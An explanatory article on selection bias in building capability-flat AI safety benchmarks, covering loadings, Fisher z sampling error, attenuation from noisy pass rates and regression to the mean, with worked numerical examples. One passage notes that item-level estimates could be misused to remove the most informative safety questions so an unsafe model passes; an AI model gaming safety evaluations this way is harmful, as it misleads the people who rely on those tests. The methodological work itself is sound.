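# Selection bias when safety benchmark items are kept for low estimated capability loading

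## What is a capability loading, and why are safety items dropped for having one?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks used to measure how safely an AI model behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or repeats a common falsehood. On many of these benchmarks, scores rise as models become more capable in general, so a developer who has only trained a larger model can appear to have trained a safer one. A benchmark builder can try to remove this dependence by dropping the items whose results rise or fall with capability. But the builder has to estimate each item's dependence from the results of a few dozen models, so the items the builder keeps will include many whose dependence looked small by chance. This is a form of selection bias, the error that arises when the rule for choosing cases is tied to the quantity being studied.

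### Items, pass rates and loadings

An item is one prompt or task in a benchmark. A scorer, which may be a fixed rule, a person or another model, marks each response as passed or failed, and what counts as a pass varies by benchmark. XSTest, for instance, mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. A model passes a harmless prompt by answering it and an unsafe one by declining. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, the results form a grid of 450 items by 81 models, with a one or a zero in each of the 36,450 cells.

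A model's pass rate on an item is the share of its responses that the scorer marks as safe. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected one response per item from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, so every pass rate is either 0 or 1. Sampling fifty responses per item would give a finer figure. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. They criticise this practice because it ignores how severe a failure is.

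A capability score is one number per model that summarises its results on tests of general capability, such as mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. An item's capability loading, or simply its loading, is the correlation between its pass rate and the capability score over the population of models. A loading near 1 means that more capable models pass the item more often, a loading near −1 means that they pass it less often, and a loading near 0 means that the pass rate has no linear relation to capability. Because nobody can run the whole population, the benchmark builder computes an estimated loading, which is the same correlation over a model pool, the set of models whose results are available.

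Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for six models and two items.

| Model | Capability score | Pass rate, item A | Pass rate, item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Write c for a model's capability score and p for its pass rate, with a bar for the average over the six models. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

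r = Σ(c − c̄)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(c − c̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Item A's pass rates average 0.7. Their deviations from that average, from the weakest model to the strongest, are −0.1, 0.2, 0, −0.2, 0.1 and 0. The capability scores already average zero, so we can multiply each deviation directly by its model's score. The products are 0.3, −0.4, 0, −0.2, 0.2 and 0, which add up to −0.1. The squared capability scores sum to 28 and the squared deviations to 0.10, and the square root of their product is 1.67. Item A's estimated loading is therefore −0.1 / 1.67, or about −0.06.

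Item B has the same six pass rates as item A, matched to different models. The two items therefore have the same average difficulty and the same spread of pass rates, but item B's products add up to 1.6 and its estimated loading is 0.96.

A loading also differs from a slope, which is how much the pass rate changes per unit of capability. If item B's pass rates ran from 0.6 to 0.8 in the same pattern, the slope would halve but the loading would still be 0.96. An item can therefore have a high loading even if its pass rate changes little with capability.

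### The safetywashing study and its successors

Concern about loadings comes largely from *Safetywashing* (2024) by Ren, Basart and colleagues, named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results on which the models differ most, and took each model's position on this first component as its capability score. The component explained 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. The scores they list range from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

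For each safety benchmark they then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the models' safety results and their capability scores. This is effectively a loading for a whole benchmark instead of a single item. They treated correlations below 40% as low; for comparison, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement (82.2%), and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions (81.2%). Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) had a weak negative correlation. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of echoing the user's opinion, had a correlation of −66.8%, so more capable models tended to do worse.

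The Brier score, a grade for probability forecasts, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. It splits into a calibration term, which measures whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and a refinement term, which shrinks as accuracy rises. Calibration error alone had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. This result is directly relevant to cutting down a benchmark, because removing the part of the measure that tracked capability left something distinct. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers design benchmarks that measure something distinct from capability and report the correlation with capability for every new one. They also warned that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

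Later work has mostly supported the finding but made it harder to summarize in a single figure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another, though benchmarks of refusal and over-refusal did not fit this pattern. More capable models can also do worse on safety. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that human ratings of safety and of adversarial harmfulness correlated negatively with most of the capability benchmarks it examined.

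The loading also depends on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. Across 20 models, its headline metric correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of harmless records that the model recognises as harmless, correlated at 0.16. The correlation for specificity had been 0.85 when only nine models were included. A loading therefore depends on the item, the scoring method and the models tested, and Ren and colleagues advised developers to reassess benchmarks as training techniques change.

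### Items of one benchmark can load differently

A correlation for a whole benchmark is an average over items that may have little in common. The 2024 results for BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, suggest this. Questions whose text leaves the answer open correlated with capability at −37.3%, while those whose text settles it correlated at 76.8%.

*BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published in September 2026, is the broadest audit of the questions inside benchmarks so far. It uses multidimensional item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates how strong each test-taker is on several abilities, how hard each question is, and how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers on each ability. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks,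 six meant to measure reasoning and ten meant to measure safety. The input didn't label the benchmarks by type, but the fit still recovered two main dimensions that correspond to general reasoning and safety.

BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and at −0.06 with the safety dimension. A typical question describes two people and requires the model to infer something about one of them, so a model can fail by confusing the two. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, correlated at −0.89 with the reasoning dimension. The benchmark counts failing to give the dangerous answer as a success, so a model that lacks the knowledge scores well.

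Two other benchmarks each contain some items that follow the safety dimension and others that lean toward general reasoning. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, lines up closely with safety overall, but its copyright items, such as a request for the lyrics of a famous song, lean toward general reasoning, possibly because a model that cannot recall the lyrics has nothing to withhold. Most of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts are harmful jailbreak prompts that follow the safety dimension, but 250 are benign prompts that test for needless refusals, and these lean toward reasoning.

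This evidence has limits. Ai2 describes the lean of these subsets in words, based on parameters of a fitted item-response model, not correlations with a capability score. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit on a different pool of models, provides a partial check for HarmBench. It also rejects the assumption that one dimension underlies all the items, but its exploratory analysis does not establish what the further dimensions are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that items within each of their eight safety benchmarks differ about tenfold in discrimination, the sharpness with which an item separates models that are strong on that benchmark from models that are weak on it. Discrimination is a different quantity from capability loading, but this variation makes uniform loadings within a benchmark hard to believe.

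If items differ in this way, accepting or rejecting whole benchmarks is wasteful. Discarding HarmBench because of its copyright items would also remove the harmful requests that track safety well, and keeping all of WildJailbreak would retain 250 prompts that partly measure something else.

### The screening procedure

A builder who wants to screen single items would proceed as follows.

1. Assemble a model pool and collect every model's responses to every candidate item. This gives a pass rate for each pair of model and item.
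2. Compute a capability score for each model from benchmarks that are not among the candidates.
3. For each item, correlate the pass rates with the capability scores across the pool. The result is the item's estimated loading.
4. Keep the item if its estimated loading falls inside the keep band, a range around zero that the builder fixes in advance, and drop it otherwise.
5. Publish the kept items as a capability-flat benchmark.

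The band also excludes items with strongly negative loadings. This is stricter than necessary for a benchmark builder worried only about safetywashing, since a score that falls with capability can't be used to advertise a more capable model. Excluding these items makes sense if the aim is to compare models of unequal capability fairly.

As of October 2026, no research group appears to have published a safety benchmark built by selecting items for low estimated capability loading. The closest case, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), draws on data from Ren and colleagues and uses whole existing benchmarks, labeled "safetywashing-proof", without selecting items. Work that does select items has had a different goal. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shorten safety benchmarks to reduce cost,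 and they choose the items that reveal most about a model, regardless of how those items relate to capability.

In this invented example, a benchmark builder has 2,000 candidate items and a pool of 20 models. The items' true loadings follow a normal distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.20, so about two thirds of them lie between 0.10 and 0.50. The builder keeps items with estimated loadings between −0.10 and 0.10, and an item counts as flat if its true loading is within that range. The builder samples enough responses from every model that chance variation in the pass rates is negligible. Real builders never see the true loadings, but fixing them here lets us compare the items the screen keeps with the items it should keep.

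Even a perfect screen could keep items that don't measure safety. An item whose scorer assigns passes at random has a true loading of zero and falls within the band. A flat item therefore does not necessarily measure safety, and the builder needs separate evidence that it does. Ai2 also points out that someone could misuse item-level estimates to find and remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

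Researchers can also account for capability by adjusting scores instead of dropping items. Wang and colleagues adjusted their benchmark scores statistically for knowledge-test results, and Desai and colleagues suggest that future work subtract the main common dimension from every benchmark. Adjustment keeps all the items, but everyone who reports a score must do it, and Ren and colleagues argue from earlier research on robustness that such norms are easily ignored once a benchmark becomes popular. The main attraction of the screen is that users would not need to adjust scores from a benchmark of flat items, provided the items really are flat.

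When a benchmark builder keeps an item because its estimated loading is near zero, that estimate is usually the only evidence that the item doesn't track capability. Estimates from a few dozen models contain chance error, so some items will pass the screen because of that error, and their published loadings will look just as good as those of the other items.

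## How precisely can a loading be estimated from a few dozen models?

An estimated loading can differ from the true loading for two reasons. The first is model-sampling error. The builder tested one particular set of models, and another set of the same size would have given a different correlation. This error raises an estimate about as often as it lowers it. The second is response noise. The builder measured each pass rate from a limited number of responses, sometimes only one. This noise moves the correlation toward zero on average, and the builder keeps items with estimates near zero. Testing more models reduces model-sampling error but not the bias toward zero, which shrinks only with more responses per model.

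### Model-sampling error

Statisticians usually measure the sampling error of a correlation on a transformed scale that Ronald Fisher introduced:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On this scale the chance error has nearly the same size whatever the true correlation is. For a pool of M models, its standard error (the typical size of the error) is

1 / √(M − 3)

Near zero, z and r are almost equal, so the standard error of z is also roughly the standard error of the loading. With 20 models, it is 1/√17, or about 0.24. Suppose an item's estimated loading from these models is 0.05, well inside the keep band of the running example. Its z is also about 0.05. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to r gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.48.

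The table shows how the error falls as the pool grows, and where the middle 95% of estimates would lie for an item with a true loading of 0 and one with a true loading of 0.30.

| Models | Standard error of z | Estimates if the true loading is 0 | Estimates if the true loading is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | −0.63 to 0.63 | −0.41 to 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.24 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.15 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
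| 100 | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 0.17 to 0.42 |

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many models. In the illustration, the builder keeps items whose estimated loading is within 0.10 of zero, which is less than half a standard error at 20 models. Even an item with a true loading of exactly zero would fall outside that range about two times in three. The builder would need about 385 models for such an item to fall inside it 95% of the time.

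Psychologists face the same problem with samples of people instead of models. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) simulated populations with known correlations, drew 100,000 samples from each, and recalculated the correlation as each sample grew from 20 cases to 1,000. When the true correlation was 0.30, 80% of the samples gave estimates that stayed within 0.10 of it from 212 cases onward, and within 0.20 from 51 cases onward. They generally advised using samples approaching 250. In one of their own questionnaire studies, a correlation fell from 0.69 after 20 participants to 0.26 after 274.

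Their code contained an error, which they have since corrected. According to nicebread's notes in *corEvol*, the repository for the new code, a misplaced parenthesis applied the tolerance to the plain correlation instead of Fisher's z. On the z scale, 212 becomes 261. The authors argue that the plain scale is better anyway, so the published figures stand but are now described as using that scale.

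Fisher's formula assumes that the models are independent random draws from the population and that both quantities are roughly normally distributed. Moderate departures from normality seem to matter little. When Schönbrodt and Perugini repeated their simulations with skewed, heavy-tailed data from real tests, the required sample sizes rose by a median of only 1.7%. Random, independent sampling is harder to defend as an assumption for AI models.

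### The agent-safety audit

Wang and colleagues enlarged their pool of models while auditing agent-safety benchmarks and reported what changed. With seven models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. This looked like a trade-off, in which models that were good at recognising harmless records were also more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

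The researchers then drew random sets of seven models from the 18, and a quarter of these sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or more in size, positive or negative. Similarly, Fisher's formula gives a standard error of 0.5 for seven models, so about 27% of sets would produce a correlation that large even if the true correlation were zero. Both scores are safety scores, so the correlation is not a loading, but the arithmetic is the same for a loading.

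Noise in the models' responses can't explain the change. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into halves and checked how well the halves agreed. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means no noise, was 0.99 for R-Judge specificity and 0.96 for AgentHarm, which would shrink a correlation between them by only 2% or 3%. The check doesn't cover variation between complete runs, because the researchers ran each model only once, but the most likely source of the early trade-off is still the choice of seven models.

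The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 to 0.16 as the pool grew from nine models to 20. This is a direct example of an unstable loading, though for a whole benchmark rather than a single item. Random sampling alone can't easily explain the drop, since the 95% interval around 0.85 at nine models runs from 0.43 to 0.97. The researchers may have singled out this figure because it moved so much. The first nine models may also have differed systematically from the later ones, in which case the interval formula understates the real uncertainty.

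Other estimates also depended on which models were included. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when the researchers removed one developer's models at a time. Across 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. That correlation was −0.16 after the researchers enlarged the pool to 40 models, and +0.07 among the 19 new models alone. The intervals around −0.44 and −0.16 both include zero, so the data don't establish that the relation changed. The researchers calculated that with 18 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.62.

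### How response noise makes an item look flat

Averaging over many items makes a benchmark score highly reliable, but it does not do the same for the estimated loading of a single item.

Suppose a model passes an item with probability p, and the builder samples K responses from it. The observed pass rate equals p plus a chance error that averages zero. One pass-or-fail response has variance p(1 − p), so an average of K responses has variance p(1 − p)/K. Write V for the variance of the true pass rates between models, and p̄ for their mean. Averaged over the models, p(1 − p) equals p̄(1 − p̄) − V, so the variance of the observed pass rates is

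V + [p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / K

The chance error is unrelated to capability, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance between the pass rate and the capability score. But a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and noise has increased one of them. The estimated loading therefore tends toward

true loading × √( V / (V + [p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / K) )

Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, described this effect in 1904, and psychologists call it attenuation.

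Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variance between models is 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.20), the average pass rate is 0.5 and the true loading is 0.50. The noise variance of a single response is then 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. With one response per model, the expected estimate is the true loading multiplied by √(0.04/0.25) = 0.4, or about 0.20. With ten responses per model, the noise variance falls to 0.021, the factor rises to 0.81 and the expected estimate is about 0.40. With fifty, it is about 0.48.

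With one response per model, an item like this one with a true loading of 0.25 would have an expected estimate of 0.10, at the edge of the keep band. The screen is therefore more likely to keep items whose results are mostly noise. Items that nearly every model passes are especially affected, because their true pass rates can differ little between models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* reports that three of the four refusal datasets in its audit had mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. If the true pass rates on an item average 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a true loading of 0.50 gives an expected estimate of about 0.10 with one response per model.

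A builder can correct the pull toward zero, on average, by dividing the estimate by the attenuation factor, but this enlarges the model-sampling error in the same proportion. With one response from each of 20 models, the factor is 0.4, so a standard error of 0.24 becomes about 0.6, which is too large to tell whether a loading falls within a band that ends at 0.10. The factor also depends on V, which a builder cannot estimate from one response per model. A column of zeros and ones has the same variance whether the models really differ or the results are noise. Estimating V takes at least two responses per model, so that the builder can check how often the same model gives the same result twice.

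### Why a slope escapes this bias

The slope from regressing the pass rate on the capability score is their covariance divided by the variance of the capability score. The spread of the pass rates doesn't enter this calculation, so noise in them makes the slope less certain without changing its expected value. In the example above, if the capability score has a standard deviation of 1, the true slope is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the pass rate rises ten percentage points for each standard deviation of capability. With one response per model, the estimated slope is still 0.10 on average, but the expected correlation drops from 0.50 to 0.20.

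Noise in the capability score biases the slope toward zero, but it is usually small because the score is based on many questions. Wang and colleagues measured MMLU with 500 questions, and the typical standard error of a model's result was 1.6 points, compared with a standard deviation of 8.7 points between models. Errors that size flatten the slope by about 3%.

A benchmark builder who screens on slopes has to accept a different definition of flatness, because an item with a small slope can still have a high loading. The advantage is that an item no longer counts as flat just because it is noisy.

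### More models or more responses

Suppose the builder can afford a fixed number of responses for each item and must divide them between models and repeats. With a capability score of variance 1 and a true loading of ρ, the variance of the estimated slope is roughly

[ V(1 − ρ²) + (p̄(1 − p̄) − V) / K ] / (M − 3)

The first term in the numerator is the variation between models that capability doesn't explain, which is 0.03 in the example. The second is the response noise, which is 0.21 for one response. Collecting more responses from each model reduces only the noise, but adding models reduces both. The next table applies the formula to 200 responses per item, with a true slope of 0.10.

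| Models | Responses per model | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.076 |

The true slope is nearly three times its standard error with 200 models, but only 1.3 times with ten. Taking two responses from each of 100 models loses very little precision, and the second response lets the builder estimate the noise, so two responses are a better default than one for anyone reporting loadings.

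In simulations of a related problem, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of 100 items from between 25 and 1,000 models. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models. They note that querying the same model again may reduce noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker. Less noisy responses also reduced the error. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models that reported a probability for the correct answer reduced the item error slightly more than adding 100 more models with right-or-wrong answers.

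The advice to prefer models over repeats has limits. A builder can repeat a prompt indefinitely but can test only the models that exist and are accessible. Many of those models are closely related. A fine-tuned copy of a model already in the pool will tend to pass and fail the same items, so it adds less information than the formula assumes. For this reason, Desai and colleagues, who drew their 53 models from 31 families, calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole families. Wang and colleagues had up to 22 models from nine developers.

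Adding models can also change the true loading. A builder who needs a larger pool will often add older and weaker models, which widens the range of capability. In the example, halving the spread of capability scores while keeping the same slope would lower the true loading from 0.50 to 0.28. Two builders with different pools can therefore get different loadings for the same item even without sampling error. The slope doesn't depend on the range of capability as long as the relation is a straight line.

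Takayama and Shimizu found that adding models with noisy right-or-wrong answers to 100 precisely measured ones at first increased the error in the item estimates, because their method gave every response equal weight. A builder who adds single-response models to a small, carefully measured pool should weight the models by their precision.

### How large are the pools in practice?

Four item-level studies from 2026 show what data a builder could realistically start from, though none estimated loadings for this type of screen. The last column gives the standard error a correlation would have with each study's number of models, if the models were independent.

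| Study | Models | Items | Result for each model and item | Standard error of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | up to 1,000 from each of 56 benchmarks | pass or fail in the item-level analysis | 0.14 |
| *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* | 81 | 398 | two judges' ratings, reduced to pass or fail | 0.11 |
| Ai2 | 100 | more than 34,000 | right or wrong | 0.10 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | up to 192 | 5,067 after filtering | one response, pass or fail | 0.07 |

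These pools are several times larger than the illustration's 20 models, and the largest would reduce the error to less than a third of what it was with 20. But a larger pool doesn't remove the attenuation from pass-or-fail results. For an item like the earlier example, 192 models with one response each would give an estimate near 0.20 with an error of 0.07. The builder would be fairly sure that the loading was below 0.35 when it was really 0.50.

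Temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, complicates the comparison. Desai and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so a second response could easily differ from the first. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used temperature 0, at which a model mostly repeats itself. Repeats would then add little, but the result shows only whether the model's most likely answer passes. A model that passes 55% of the time at a higher temperature can therefore look the same as one that passes 95% of the time, and a loading based on such data describes a different pass rate from the one users see at normal settings.

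*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used only seven models to calculate how strongly each of 30 scenarios correlates with the total score on the other 29, and the results ranged from −0.02 to 0.95. Even if all 30 scenarios had the same true correlation, estimates from seven models could spread about this widely by chance, provided the scenarios' errors were independent. The ranking of these scenarios therefore carries little information.

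Item-response models don't remove the problem, and they can make it worse because they have more parameters to estimate. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an attempt to fit a difficulty and a discrimination for each item using responses from 15 language models. The classical recommendation is at least 200 test-takers. The fit failed to converge and produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1, on a scale where values beyond ±3 are normally rare. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also report that fits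 without added constraints are usually unstable at the scale of their data.

One older result is more favourable to small pools. *Item Analysis with Small Samples* (1980) drew random samples of 16 to 1,024 from 5,200 university applicants who had taken three multiple-choice tests. On three of five measures of accuracy, the necessary sample was considerably smaller than the traditional recommendation. The study concerned situations in which an item's exact value matters less than its position relative to other items or to a critical value, as is the case with a keep band. Small samples can sort items well if the items differ by much more than the estimation error, but in the running illustration the true loadings have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the error at 20 models is about as large. More than half of the variation among the 2,000 estimated loadings is therefore chance, and part of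 that chance is common to many items because the same 20 models answered them all.

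## Why do the kept items depend on capability more than their estimates say?

Suppose one item in the running illustration has an estimated loading of zero. Its true loading could be 0.20, with an error of −0.20, or −0.20, with an error of +0.20. The two errors are equally likely, but true loadings centre on 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so about 20 times as many items lie near 0.20 as near −0.20. Counting errors of every size, an estimate of zero is too low about seven times in eight.

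This is regression to the mean, the tendency of items picked for an extreme estimate to lie nearer the average when measured again. An estimate near zero is extreme if the average is 0.30, and the builder keeps only items with such estimates. People usually associate the term with very high scores. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), for example, starts with the largest few of many estimates, which are likely to be substantially too high.

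### How large the gap is

Write L for an item's true loading and x for its estimated loading. Across the candidate items, L has mean m and variance t². The estimate is x = L + e, where the error e averages zero, has variance s² and is unrelated to L. The slope of a regression of L on x is their covariance divided by the variance of x. Because e is unrelated to L, the covariance is t² and the variance of x is t² + s², so the slope is

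B = t² / (t² + s²)

Both L and x average m, and a regression line passes through the averages. The expected true loading of an item with estimate x is therefore

m + B(x − m)

If L and e are both normally distributed, this relation is exact, and the true loadings of items that share an estimate vary around the value it gives with variance B × s². The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the same results from Bayes' rule. *Kelley's Paradox* (2000) recounts that Truman Kelley described such an equation in educational testing in 1927, for estimating an examinee's true score. His equation moves the observed score toward the mean of the examinee's group, and moves it further if the test is less reliable. B corresponds to the test's reliability, because it is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between items.

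In the illustration, t² is 0.04 and s² is 1/17, or 0.059, so B is 0.04/0.099, or about 0.40. An item with an estimate of exactly zero has an expected true loading of 0.30 + 0.40 × (0 − 0.30), or about 0.18. The true loadings of such items have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so roughly two thirds of them lie between 0.02 and 0.33.

An item's expected true loading varies little across the keep band. It is 0.14 at the lower edge, where the estimate is −0.10, and 0.22 at the upper edge. Both values exceed 0.10, the margin that defines a flat item. The expected true loading reaches zero only at an estimate of about −0.44, far outside the band.

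The 2,000 estimates have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.31. About 16% of them fall in the keep band, so the builder keeps about 320 items. Their estimated loadings average 0.01, but their true loadings, which the builder can't see, average 0.18. Many of these items are false flats.

The screen still lowers the average true loading by 0.12, from 0.30 among the candidates to 0.18 among the kept items. Judging by the estimates, the reduction would be 0.29. The ratio of the real reduction to the apparent one is B, about 40%.

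These figures assume that the error is normal and equally large for every item, which is only approximately true of a correlation. If pass rates and capability scores are jointly normal, the exact distribution of a correlation from 20 models gives an expected true loading of about 0.16 at an estimate of zero, instead of 0.18. The simpler formula is close enough for the comparisons here.

The next table repeats the calculation for other pool sizes and leaves the rest of the illustration unchanged.

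| Models | B | Expected true loading at an estimate of zero | Items kept | Average true loading of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 290 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 320 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 310 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 300 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 290 | 0.05 |

Without estimation error, the kept items would have an average loading of 0.02, because more candidates lie near the upper edge of the band than near the lower one. The number of kept items hardly changes from row to row, and their average estimate stays between 0.00 and 0.02. A builder with ten models and a builder with 200 would therefore get benchmarks of about the same length with about the same published loadings, but the true loadings would average nearly five times as high in the ten-model benchmark.

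Response noise, which the illustration leaves out, widens the gap between the kept items' estimated and true loadings. Suppose the builder collects one response from each of the 20 models and, as in the earlier example, this shrinks every item's expected estimate to 0.4 of its true loading. The estimates now average 0.12 instead of 0.30, so many more of them fall in the keep band. The builder keeps about 550 items, and their true loadings average 0.27, compared with 0.30 for all items, so the screen has removed almost none of the dependence on capability.

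### Which way the bias points

The formula moves every estimate toward m, the average loading of the candidate items. If the candidates averaged −0.30 instead of 0.30, the kept items would have estimates near zero but true loadings averaging −0.18, so the finished benchmark would favour weaker models. Candidates drawn from sycophancy tests might well have a negative average, since more capable models tended to do worse on such tests in the 2024 safetywashing study.

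When the candidates' loadings average exactly zero, the underestimates and overestimates among the kept items balance, so the average estimate and the average true loading are both zero. However, the true loadings are still more spread out than the estimates. With t and s as in the illustration, the kept items' true loadings have a standard deviation of about 0.16, while their estimates have a standard deviation of only about 0.06 because the keep band limits their range. The errors also balance only across the full set. If a user selects one topic or reports results for each category of harm, the errors within a group may mostly run in the same direction.

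The choice of m matters when the candidates come from different sources. Brennan (2012) points out in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that examinees have as many regressed scores as groups they belong to. The same is true of items. Suppose half the candidates come from a benchmark whose loadings average zero and half from one whose loadings average 0.60, both with a spread of 0.20. Among items with an estimate of zero, those from the first benchmark have an expected true loading of zero and those from the second have one of 0.36. A builder can't tell these items apart from their estimates alone, but can if their sources were recorded.

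*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) gives a formula for how much the results for related items should affect the estimate for one item. Its setting is a laboratory that screens similar drug compounds. Suppose one compound has an observed effect of 3, the error variance is 0.5, and true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true effect is then 2. Now suppose the laboratory has also tested 99 compounds of the same chemical class, their observed effects average 1, and all compounds in a class share one true effect. The formula then gives an expected true effect of about 1.0, because the other 99 results provide nearly all the evidence. Real classes lie between these two cases, and so do the items of a benchmark.

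### The objection that each estimate is unbiased

With response noise set aside, the correlation formula has almost no bias toward low values: a correlation computed from 20 models understates a true value of 0.30 by less than 0.01 on average. That bias seems far too small to explain an average error of 0.17 in the kept items' estimates.

If an item's true loading is 0.30, its estimates average 0.30 over all the pools of 20 models that the builder might have assembled, so they are unbiased. But the item enters the benchmark only if its estimate falls in the keep band, which happens with about 15% of pools. In those pools, the estimate is always at least 0.20 too low, and about 0.28 too low on average.

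Errors in estimated loading average zero over all 2,000 candidate items, but −0.17 over the 320 kept items and +0.03 over the 1,680 dropped items. The builder publishes only the kept items, which leaves out the small positive errors that would offset the negative ones.

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in educational testing, includes this restriction. Brennan quotes one common form of its main assumption, that errors average zero in any group of examinees not selected by observed scores. He also notes that a regression of observed scores on true scores always has a slope of 1, whereas a regression of true scores on observed scores has a slope equal to the reliability, and neither line is the inverse of the other. The builder's objection relies on the first regression, but a reader of the finished benchmark needs the second, because they know the estimates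 and want the true loadings.

Brennan's limiting case is a group of examinees who all have the same observed score. The equivalent here is a set of items whose estimated loadings are all exactly zero. Each item's error is then its true loading with the sign reversed, so error hides all the variation in the true loadings, and studying those estimates further could not recover it.

*On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) makes the same distinction for studies that measure thousands of features at once. A feature's estimate is unbiased if the feature was chosen in advance, but biased if it was chosen for having the largest estimate.

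An item can depend on capability more than its estimate suggests even if the builder had planned to include it anyway. Senn's first simulation shows why. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew ten true drug effects from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and added measurement error with variance 4. He picked one of the ten drugs at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest observed effect in the other 500. He then regressed the true effects on the observed ones in each group. The slope was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the selected picks, against a theoretical value of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. An observed effect of a given size implied the same expected true effect whether or not Senn had selected it for being large.

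The same holds for an item the builder chose in advance whose estimate then came out at zero. If it comes from the same population as the other candidates, its expected true loading is also 0.18. The screen fills the benchmark with items whose true loadings are expected to exceed their estimates, so the errors add up instead of canceling out, though the screen doesn't make any single item's estimate worse.

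Separate evidence about the item, such as a good reason to expect that capability has no bearing on the answer or an earlier estimate from other models, would protect it by placing it in a population with m closer to zero. Senn's second simulation shows that the choice of population matters. When he drew the ten drugs in each run from a class with its own unknown average, the slopes for random and selected picks were no longer the same, though both remained far below 1. A builder who uses a single m for all candidates assumes there are no such classes, and also ignores the chance error that the items share.

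### Regression to the mean in real data

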